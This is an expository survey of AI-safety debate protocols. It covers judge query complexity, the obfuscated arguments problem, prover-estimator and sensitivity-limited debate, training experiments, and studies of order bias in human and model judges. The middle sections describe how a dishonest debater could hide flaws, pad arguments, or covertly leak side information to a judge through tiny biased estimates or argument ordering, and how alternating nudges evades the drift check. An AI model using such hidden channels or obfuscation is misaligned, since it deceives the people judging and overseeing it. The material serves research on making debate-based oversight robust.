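Padding the calculation with steps that don't affect the result leaves $K$ unchanged, so it adds to the debaters' work but not to the number of human judgements. The guarantee assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately and that the calculation is short enough for them to carry out in full. Larger arguments can run into the obfuscated arguments problem, which prover-estimator debate addresses.

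### How few bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work as the number of bits the judge reads from the transcript and the data the question is about. The paper defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict.

Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then writes the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads this 20-bit number, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the total is $\log_2 s+3$. If Alice added about a million more irrelevant gates, the judge would read only one more bit, because Bob's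 number would be one bit longer.

The same method can shorten a debate whose judge would normally read everything. After the original debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, can decide every problem in PSPACE. The judge can also decide problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class where the computer gets a short piece of advice for each input length, but no problems outside that class.

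The judge can't manage with many fewer bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible sequences of bit values. If the right verdict depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits.

Their most useful result for the addition test is that removing a round the judge would never read, however the debate went, doesn't change who has a winning strategy. A debater's later moves might depend on what the opponent said in that round, but a debater with a winning strategy can imagine any reply in the missing round, work out its own move there, and carry on as if both had happened. Adding unread rounds is harmless too, like the remark about the weather in the ledger debate, so the game passes the addition test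 for this kind of padding.

The order of the turns still matters for text that the judge could have read but didn't. In the circuit debate, the judge reads only three of Alice's million bits, but could have read any of them. If Bob had to name a gate before Alice wrote down her outputs, she could fill in that gate correctly and put a mistake somewhere else.

Alice could also exploit repetition by writing the output of a gate twice, with different values. She could then use one value as the input to some later gates and the other for the rest, much as she gave two meanings to "between 5 and 10". The rules can prevent this by treating the second value as the output of a new gate that copies the first, so that Bob can point to the mismatch.

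Without Bob's help, padding would be a serious problem. A judge who checked one gate at random out of 1,000 would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a single false gate, and adding 9,000 correct gates would lower this to one in 10,000. A judge can do much better by using randomness in a more sophisticated way. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that such a judge can decide every PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. That number excludes bits of the input, so the result doesn't contradict the 20 readings above. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker later made such debates almost as short as the circuit that defines the ordinary version.

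Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate. The results don't establish whether a judge would need to read so little of a debate between real language models. A human judge can also learn little from three isolated bits of an ordinary argument, and ambiguity does the most harm when a short passage is read out of context.

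### What else the transcript can reveal

So far, a debate has counted as successful if the judge reached the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater who wins honestly but also has another aim. In its example, the debaters argue over whether a bridge is unsafe. One of them also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge was not asked to decide. Many pieces of evidence would prove that the bridge is unsafe, so this debater can choose those that also point to poor maintenance.

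They measure this with mutual information. Let $Q$ be the answer to the side question, $X$ the question under debate and $o(t)$ the judge's view of the transcript. The disclosure is

$$I(Q;o(t)\mid X)=H(Q\mid X)-H(Q\mid o(t),X),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an uncertainty of one bit. The disclosure is zero if the transcript reveals nothing about $Q$, and one bit if it settles such a question completely.

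Holland and colleagues give an example of a search with several correct answers, which we can restate using the ledgers. Bob has to show the judge one duplicated sale, and the verdict on the accounts is the same whichever one he shows. The side question is whether the north office or the south office made most of the duplicates. Suppose one office made three-quarters of them, and the judge thinks it equally likely to be either. If Bob picks a duplicate at random and it comes from the north office, the judge's belief that the north office made most of them rises from 50% to 75%. On average, a random choice discloses 0.19 bits about the side question. If the judge knows that Bob always picks a duplicate from the office that made most of them, his choice discloses the full bit.

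The order of arguments can also carry information. Five arguments can be arranged in 120 different orders, enough to convey 6.9 bits to someone who knows the code. A debater who wants to send a message this way as well as win has more freedom if the verdict passes the reordering test, because the debater can then use all 120 orders without affecting the result, instead of only the orders that win.

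### How small nudges add up

Holland and colleagues study this in detail for the doubly-efficient protocol. Alice knows the answer to a yes-or-no side question, written as $Q=1$ for yes and $Q=-1$ for no. At each step she makes an honest estimate of the probability and then adds $\Delta Q$, where $\Delta$ is a small number. All her estimates are therefore slightly too high if the answer is yes and slightly too low if it is no.

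If $\Delta$ is less than $1/(16d)$, an honest Bob will almost never have grounds for a challenge. Alice's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the calculation itself ends in yes. Yet over $T$ steps, the transcript discloses at least an amount proportional to

$$H(Q\mid X)\,\min(1,\Delta^2T).$$

This lower bound doubles when the number of steps doubles and quadruples when the nudge doubles, until $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1. The result assumes that no step is nearly certain to go one way and that the judge starts out unsure about $Q$.

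For example, suppose every step is an independent question with an even chance of a yes, and Alice nudges each estimate by one percentage point. An observer who guesses $Q$ from whether there were more yeses or noes is right about 58% of the time after 100 steps and about 98% of the time after 10,000. The nudges that Holland and colleagues prove safe for Alice are much smaller, below 1/2400 even if $K=1$. With a nudge just under this limit, the observer would need nearly six million steps to be right 98% of the time.

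A challenge can reveal the answer immediately, because it shows the judge the disputed estimate. If honest estimates are always multiples of 0.001 and Alice's nudge is 0.0004, she reports 0.5124 or 0.5116 where an honest debater would have reported 0.512, and the judge can read $Q$ from the last digit.

Reading less of the transcript limits how much information the judge can learn, but may not prevent disclosure. A judge who reads 23 bits can learn at most 23 bits, but the answer to a yes-or-no question takes only one bit.

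### Checking for a steady drift

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's last $W$ estimates together. The judge samples human answers for each of those steps and averages the signed differences between her estimates and the samples. Unlike honest errors, which tend to cancel out, steady nudges in one direction remain in the average. The judge rules against Alice if the average difference is at least $1/(4d\sqrt W)$ in either direction.

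With this sliding-window check, Alice provably still wins at least 60% of the time if she is right and makes honest estimates. If she adds a steady nudge of $1/(d\sqrt W)$ or more, her chance of winning falls to at most 1/150. The debaters don't need more samples at each step, but the judge does. For the guarantee to cover nudges as small as $1/(16d)$, the size that could previously pass unnoticed, the window must span 256 steps. The judge would then need about 560 times as many human answers as for an ordinary challenge, or roughly 11 billion if $K=1$. Halving the detectable nudge again would require a window four times as long.

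Alice can also avoid the check by varying the direction of her nudges. She could nudge her estimates up on odd steps and down on even ones if the answer to the side question is yes, and do the reverse if it is no. The nudges would cancel out in the average, but an observer who knew the pattern could still recover the answer. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the steady nudges they study and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

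A judge can therefore reach the same verdict in two debates but learn different things from them. For example, a judge who correctly finds that a bridge is unsafe may also come to believe that the maintenance company is to blame, and may later have to decide who pays for the repairs. Verdict invariance requires only that $J(o(t))=J(o(t'))$. To stop a debater from sending messages through the order of its arguments, a designer needs the stronger condition $o(t)=o(t')$. Showing the judge an alphabetical list of the arguments would achieve this, but the debater would still choose which true arguments go on the list. Holland and colleagues suggest restricting access to transcripts, shortening debates or making debaters round their estimates, but have not worked out how any of these would affect the verdicts.

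## Claims split into many sub-claims: how much one error may change

Bob can find the faulty transfer in a list of a million by repeatedly halving the list, but only if he knows each time which half contains it. If he knows only that the year-end balances are wrong, he has to guess at each of the 20 halvings, and his chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. A dishonest debater can create this situation by defending a false claim with a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write out her whole argument. Two later protocols let her leave most of it unwritten, but limit how much small errors in the sub-claims may change her conclusion.

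### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice argues that it has none by picking a number X and claiming that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger. Bob knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but he can't reliably tell which, because that would let him find the factors. Whichever he disputes, Alice splits it into narrower ranges, and the debate almost always ends at a range that contains no factors.

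The trick also works outside number theory. To defend any false claim F, Alice can pick a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and make the sub-claims "A" and "if A, then F". Only the first is false if A is false, and only the second is false if A is true. Alice can split each sub-claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

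Under the addition test, the extra sub-claims defeat an honest opponent. If Alice had to stop after one split, the judge could check both parts and Bob would win. Each further round halves Bob's chance of finding the false sub-claim, even though nearly everything Alice adds is true. The PSPACE and NEXP results avoid this only by giving Bob unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can settle only problems in MA, the class of problems for which a judge with polynomial time and random choices can check a complete written proof.

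The judge can't distrust every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose Alice is right and her argument has 1,024 steps, all of which must hold. Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere but says he can't find it. The judge checks one step and finds it correct, but would almost certainly have found the same if Alice were lying. When Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments about physics, less than half of each argument contained about 30 sub-claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a sub-claim to side with the honest debater. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if random checks would reveal any error that made it wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would need many flaws to be wrong.

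### Betting on the estimates

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims into an answer to the claim they support. Bob gives an opening estimate for Alice's main claim, and each round then goes as follows.

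1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
3. A computer draws one combination using those probabilities and applies the agreed rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
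4. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more closely Bob's opening estimate matches her answer.

Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says this estimate is too low and the judge checks the sub-claim she picks, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Saying the estimate is too high doesn't help her either.

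The paper proves that Bob has a good reply of this kind to every strategy Alice might use. Alice cannot tell his estimates apart from the truth on average, and producing them takes a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's own. The proof starts with uniform estimates and corrects them wherever Alice could still profit. This procedure uses the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice, but it shows that a suitable strategy exists.

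Padding could greatly increase the computation Bob needs. The proved bound on the size of his strategy contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each round, so every extra sub-claim multiplies the bound by at least eight. With ten sub-claims, this factor alone is about a billion. The theorem therefore treats $q$ as a small fixed number.

### Protecting an honest prover

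Bob could also lie by badly underestimating a true claim and spreading the error thinly over the sub-claims, so that no single estimate looks far wrong. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

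The possible rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ from one round to the next. To see how this protects Alice, take a debate with one split and $\rho=4$. The starting reward is at most 1/16, the reward for spotting an inconsistency is at most 1/4, and the reward from the judge's check is at most 1. Suppose the main claim is true and Bob's opening estimate is too low by $e$. His largest error on any sub-claim is $s$, so by stability the combined answer is wrong with probability at most $4s$. Alice says the opening estimate is too low and then sends the judge to the sub-claim with the largest error. Her expected total is at least

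$$\frac{1-e}{16}+\frac{e-4s}{4}+s=\frac{1}{16}+\frac{3e}{16}.$$

Bob's errors on the sub-claims cancel out, and his lie about the main claim costs him $3e/16$.

The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his reply knowing it. If Alice can answer every sub-claim in her own argument and the argument is stable, she answers correctly on almost all questions in every such equilibrium. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds of splitting, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600.

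An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects that error.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same idea of stability without asking Bob for estimates. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers yes or no to each one. She loses if applying the agreed rule to those answers doesn't give her answer to the original claim. Bob then calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit set in advance, he objects and wins. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the next round. After the last round, the judge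 answers the remaining sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted. Bob therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her in a lie if he picks a random paper from those she counted. With 12 papers, Alice counts eight, at least two of them wrongly.

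If Alice says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one error among those 50 would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and a single random check would find it only one time in 50. Under the protocol he doesn't have to look for it, because he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

The sensitivity limit forces a liar to tell bigger lies. The table shows the choices for 12 papers. In it, $\rho$ measures sensitivity, and Bob's chance of catching a lie with one pick is at least $1/\rho$.

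| Papers Alice counts in support | Number that must be wrong if there is no majority | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |

If only six papers support the claim, Alice would like to count seven and hide one lie among them. Under a limit of 4 she has to count at least eight, which takes two lies and gives Bob a better chance of finding one.

### Calculating the sensitivity

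The measure $\rho$ is called fractional block sensitivity, and it comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Call a set $B$ of sub-claims sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in $B$ would change the combined answer. Now give each sensitive set a weight $w_B$, and make the total as large as possible without letting any sub-claim belong to sets whose weights add up to more than 1:

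$$\rho=\max\sum_B w_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_B\ge 0,\quad \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every sub-claim } i.$$

This is a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear limits. In the example with eight papers out of 12, any two of Alice's eight papers form a sensitive set. Dividing the eight into four separate pairs and giving each pair a weight of 1 makes the total 4.

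To show that no other choice does better, we can use the dual program, which puts weights $t_i$ on the sub-claims themselves:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive set } B.$$

For the minimum problem, we can give each of the eight papers a weight of 1/2 and the other four a weight of zero. Every sensitive set contains at least two of the eight, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight of all twelve papers is again 4. The total in the maximum problem can never exceed the total in the minimum problem, so both solutions are optimal.

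Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$. If Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong, her wrong answers to the sub-claims form a sensitive set, because correcting them all would change the result. The set's weight is at least 1 and the total weight is $\rho$, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least $1/\rho$. This bound holds for any agreed rule, not only a majority vote. The two papers also show that a decomposition with correct answers is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most $\rho$, so the estimator and the random picker need the same kind of argument from an honest Alice.

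### The cost of catching a lie

The judge catches Alice's false claim only if it leads to a false sub-claim in every round. With $d$ rounds, this happens with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so catching her takes roughly $\rho^d$ debates. If $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, a lying Alice loses each debate with probability at least 1/64, and 191 debates catch her with probability at least 95%. An honest Alice with an argument inside the limit never loses, so the judge can reject her answer after one loss.

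If each split has 99 sub-claims, three rounds of splitting produce 970,299 claims at the bottom, and checking them all would take much longer than running the debates. But if Alice counts 66 of the 99 in support at each step, $\rho$ is only about 3.9, and the same 191 debates are enough.

No other protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that when every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a judge needs a number of answers proportional to $\rho^d$, even with an honest Bob's help. For 95% reliability with $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the minimum is 58 answers. With one split, for example, if the judge checks only one paper, at least one of the four pairs has no more than a 1/4 chance of including it. If the two papers in that pair are the false ones, the correct verdict changes, but at least three times in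 four the judge sees exactly what an honest debate would have shown. The proof assumes that the judge is never asked the same question for two different sub-claims at the bottom. A protocol that beats this bound would need to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

The other improvement is that Bob no longer has to adapt his strategy to Alice's, as he does in prover-estimator debate. He makes the same calculation and the same kind of random pick whatever she is trying to do, and he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false or be able to answer them. An honest Alice likewise wins whatever Bob does. The paper therefore calls honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither needs to predict the other's behaviour. For Bob, this relies on repeating the debate, because a liar can still win most individual debates. The guarantee also covers each question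 separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average, so it can fail on some questions.

The random pick also protects Bob against a more capable Alice. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the earlier protocol, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes similar abilities on both sides, and that a stronger Alice might make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. In the newer protocol, knowing where the flaw is doesn't help Alice, because she has to give all her answers before Bob picks.

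### Arguments in which every step matters

Neither protocol solves the problem with the argument about a million transfers. If a conclusion needs all of its $n$ sub-claims to be true, each one alone forms a sensitive set, so $\rho=n$. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half makes each step look less sensitive, with $\rho=2$, but the argument then needs 20 rounds, and $2^{20}$ is again 1,048,576. An honest debater whose only argument has this form must either exceed the limit or take part in about a million debates.

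Beth Barnes made this objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She thought the technical work impressive but said it didn't solve her original examples, where the problem is to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol can always block obfuscation by rejecting both kinds. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. For mathematics, where a proof usually needs every step, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

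If Bob only picks at random, a judge might not need him. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs protocols in which the judge spot-checks the work of a single AI system. These protocols work when a small share of wrong answers wouldn't change the result. In the example of the 12 papers, a spot check of one paper chosen at random finds one of the two false ones with probability 1/6. Bob's chance is 1/4, because he picks only from the papers that Alice counts. The single-AI protocols also need a calculation laid out in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to split each claim when the debate reaches it. They too face a limit when every answer matters, because the judge would then have to check them all.

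### Reordering, repeating and adding sub-claims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* doesn't apply the three tests, but we can derive the results from its definitions. The most important one concerns the agreed rule, which accepts or rejects a list of sub-claims. If the rule accepts a list, correct answers to the sub-claims must produce the correct answer to the main claim. A debater who proposes a rejected list loses at once.

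Reordering is harmless under a majority rule, or under a rule that requires every sub-claim to be true. If Alice moves each answer along with its sub-claim, the sensitive sets contain the same claims, $\rho$ is unchanged, and Bob's chance of picking each claim stays the same. Some rules depend on position. Suppose the conclusion depends on sub-claim 2 if sub-claim 1 is true, and on sub-claim 3 otherwise. Swapping sub-claims 1 and 2 could then change the conclusion, so the rule has to refer to the claims by their content, or the protocol has to reject the new order.

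The order of moves matters more. Bob has to pick a sub-claim after Alice has given her answers, because otherwise she could lie only about the ones he didn't pick. The same is true of the gates in the circuit debate.

If every sub-claim must be true, listing one of them twice adds nothing, as with contraction in logic. But the calculation treats the copies as separate claims that could have different answers, so $\rho$ rises. With four sub-claims and a limit of 4, an honest Alice who lists one of them twice has a sensitivity of 5 and loses. In the extreme case, all the sub-claims are the same, so the argument depends on only one answer. The rule could avoid this penalty by merging copies before Bob's calculation.

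Under a majority rule, copies can make a false claim look true. Suppose only six of the 12 papers support Alice's claim, so there is no majority. If she lists each of those six twice, she has 12 supporting entries out of 18. At least three of those 12 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=12/3=4$, and she passes the sensitivity check. Bob's random picks can't catch her either, because all her answers are true. The only protection is the requirement that the agreed rule reject any list whose correct answers lead to a false conclusion.

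Irrelevant true statements make no difference if the rule doesn't depend on them, because Bob gives them a weight of zero and never picks them. If the rule requires every statement on the list to be true, each extra one raises $\rho$ by 1. Alice could then hide one false sub-claim among 99 true ones and cut Bob's chance of picking it from 1/4 to 1/100, unless $\rho$ is limited. With a limit of 4, she loses as soon as she adds a fifth statement.

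A majority rule that counted irrelevant statements as votes would be dangerous, because padding would make a fragile argument look robust. If 50 of 99 papers support Alice's claim, $\rho$ is 50. If she adds 46 true statements about the weather, she has 96 of 145 votes, and $\rho$ falls to 4. But if one of her 50 papers is wrong, she loses her majority among the papers, while the padded vote still supports her claim by a wide margin. A rule that can't distinguish in advance between a true count of 50 and one of 49 therefore has to reject the padded list.

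The table gives the value of $\rho$ after each change. The majority column assumes that Alice originally counted eight papers out of 12. Except in the last row, it also assumes that the rule accepts the list and counts every entry.

| Change to the list | $\rho$ if all four sub-claims must be true | $\rho$ for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 |
| New order | 4 | 4 |
| One supporting sub-claim appears twice | 5 | 3 |
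| Every sub-claim appears twice | 8 | 4 |
| Four irrelevant true statements | 8 | 3 |
| Four irrelevant true statements that the rule ignores | 4 | 4 |

If the rule meets the requirement and $\rho$ and $d$ are fixed, letting Alice list more sub-claims doesn't change what either side can guarantee. An honest Alice can leave out the extra ones, and Bob still catches a liar with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, however long the list is.

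Alice might also repeat a claim as its only sub-claim. The sensitivity of that step is 1, so Bob has no objection. If she does this in every round, the original question reaches the judge, who can't answer it. The theorem assumes that the judge can answer whatever remains after the last round, so the rule must also reject this repetition. In Barnes and Christiano's protocol, a small penalty for choosing the next claim discourages similar loops.

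All this is easier with formal statements than with ordinary evidence. Two papers may report the same experiment under different titles, and somebody has to notice this before the rule can merge or reject them. Brown-Cohen and Irving raise the related question of whether a judge in their own protocol who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

### An attempt to train the debaters

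The theorems show that honesty is rewarded once the debaters play well enough, but they don't show that training will teach debaters to play that well. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this in *When Debate Fails* by training language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defended a proposed answer by splitting it into sub-claims, and the estimator gave each one a probability. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

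Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou trained the estimator for up to 100 steps to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Every fifth step, they also trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding the estimator's errors and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. They repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters.

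Neither debater learned much. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without improving steadily. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

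Guan and Hou note that these results don't contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer its own sub-claims, that its arguments are stable and that the estimator replies well, and the trained models met none of these assumptions. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator with a reward for accuracy on labelled sub-claims, whereas in the theorem's game its payoff is the opposite of the prover's.

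Guan and Hou go further and call the failure structural rather than a result of scale. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all the models were small and a run of 100 steps updated the prover only about 20 times. Training the largest model for 120 steps took four days. The debates were also too short to contain deeply hidden flaws, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments directly. The experiment does show that giving small models incentives that are right in theory isn't enough to teach them to split claims sensibly, which both protocols require.

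Training with a simpler kind of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a Google DeepMind experiment in which one model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a third judged the exchange. Training against the judge alone gave lower peak accuracy than training on the correct answers, and adding the critic closed about 45% of that gap. However, the judge read the whole debate, and the protocol had no agreed rule for combining sub-claims and no limit on how much one error could change the result.

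## Experiments on judges: swapped order, extra turns and longer arguments

When a judge reads a whole debate, as in the Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems, the order and length of the arguments can affect the verdict. An ideal Bayesian judge would ignore order and length but would take account of any new facts in the longer argument. Several experiments from 2026 measured how far people and language models fall short of this ideal.

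### People and the first speaker

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. Each participant read one debate but not the story. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had thought guilty. Each debater gave three speeches, first describing the case, then making an accusation and finally rebutting the other side. Participants earned a bonus for picking the culprit.

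Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon or padding. In the other four debates, which 72 people judged, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%.

However, the study used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in all its versions. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain the gap. Among participants who explained their decisions, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. If order had no effect and had been assigned to the stories at random, the culprit's accuser would have spoken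 first in the two easiest stories one time in six.

Six language models also judged the four unmanipulated debates, and they didn't find the first pair of stories easier. They picked the culprit in five of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and in eight of 12 when it spoke second. But people and models may find different stories hard, so the first pair may still have been easier for people. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to show judges the same debate in both orders.

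### The same arguments in both orders

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the effect of argument order with language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements on 100 points of science and technology. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research that it later abandoned. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time in each round. The researchers then presented every debate to the judges twice, once with the correct side's argument first in each round and once with it second.

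Each judge gave an answer before and after reading the debate. In some versions, the judge's instructions also assigned it a general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. The table shows how often judges with no assigned belief, or with a correct one, picked the right statement.

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct side first | Correct side second |
|---|---|---|---|
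| Llama 3.1 8B, no assigned belief | 74.4% | 83.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no assigned belief | 72.3% | 67.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, correct belief | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct belief | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, correct belief | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, correct belief | 91.4% | 90.9% | 96.0% |

For the three small open models, whether the debate helped usually depended on which side came first. When the assigned belief was correct, all three became more accurate if the correct side came first and much less accurate if it came second. Gemma's verdict must have changed with the order in at least 65% of these debates, because its scores in the two orders differ by 65 percentage points. Without an assigned belief, Gemma did worse after the debate in either order, so order explains only part of its decline. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better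 when the correct side came second, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Judges assigned a false belief were usually wrong in both orders, but the small models again did better when the correct side came first. Across several ways of instilling the belief, Llama was right 39.8% of the time with the correct side first and 22.1% with it second.

### Legal disputes with no agreed answer

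Order may matter more in close cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Other models acted as judges, in 20 set-ups that varied in model size and in how much the model reasoned before answering.

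To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the disputes between their strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, and their weakest, GPT-4o, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. As a control, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the cases without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its usual answer. They conclude that order had a substantial effect beyond this variation for almost every judge.

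That conclusion is too strong for some of the judges. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, because either run could be the unusual one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree in about 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how its unusual answers were spread over the 15 appeals. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, within that range. The table shows the same comparison for five of the judges.

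| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Changes expected by chance | Verdicts for the party presented first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, higher reasoning | 11% | 8–15% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, higher reasoning | 18% | 3–6% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 31% | 14–24% | 58% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 12–21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% | 51% |

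Even this comparison is rough, because a judge may be more or less consistent when it has arguments to read. Running the same prompt with the arguments included twice would be a better control.

The last column shows that an average can hide the effect of order. GPT-5 nano sided with the first party about half the time, but swapping the order changed its verdict more often than if it had decided by coin toss. When a verdict changes, the judge has picked either whichever party came first both times or whichever came second both times. For GPT-5 nano, those shares were about 30% and 28%, so they nearly cancel out in the average. For Mistral Small, they were about 3% and 32%, so almost all its changes came from favouring whichever party it read about last.

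According to the paper's table, seven of the 20 set-ups had a statistically significant preference, two for the first party and five for the second. The text includes Gemini as an eighth, but the table shows no significant preference for it.

### Why some studies favour the first speaker and others the second

The studies report order effects in different ways, but we can put them on a common scale. If a judge is right with probability $a_1$ when the correct side comes first and $a_2$ when it comes second, and the two orders are equally common, the share of verdicts for the side presented first is

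$$\frac{a_1+(1-a_2)}{2}.$$

A judge with no preference for either position scores 50%. The people in the detective study score 61%. Llama and Gemma, with no assigned belief, both score 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores between 47% and 49%. The legal judges score between 35% and 58%.

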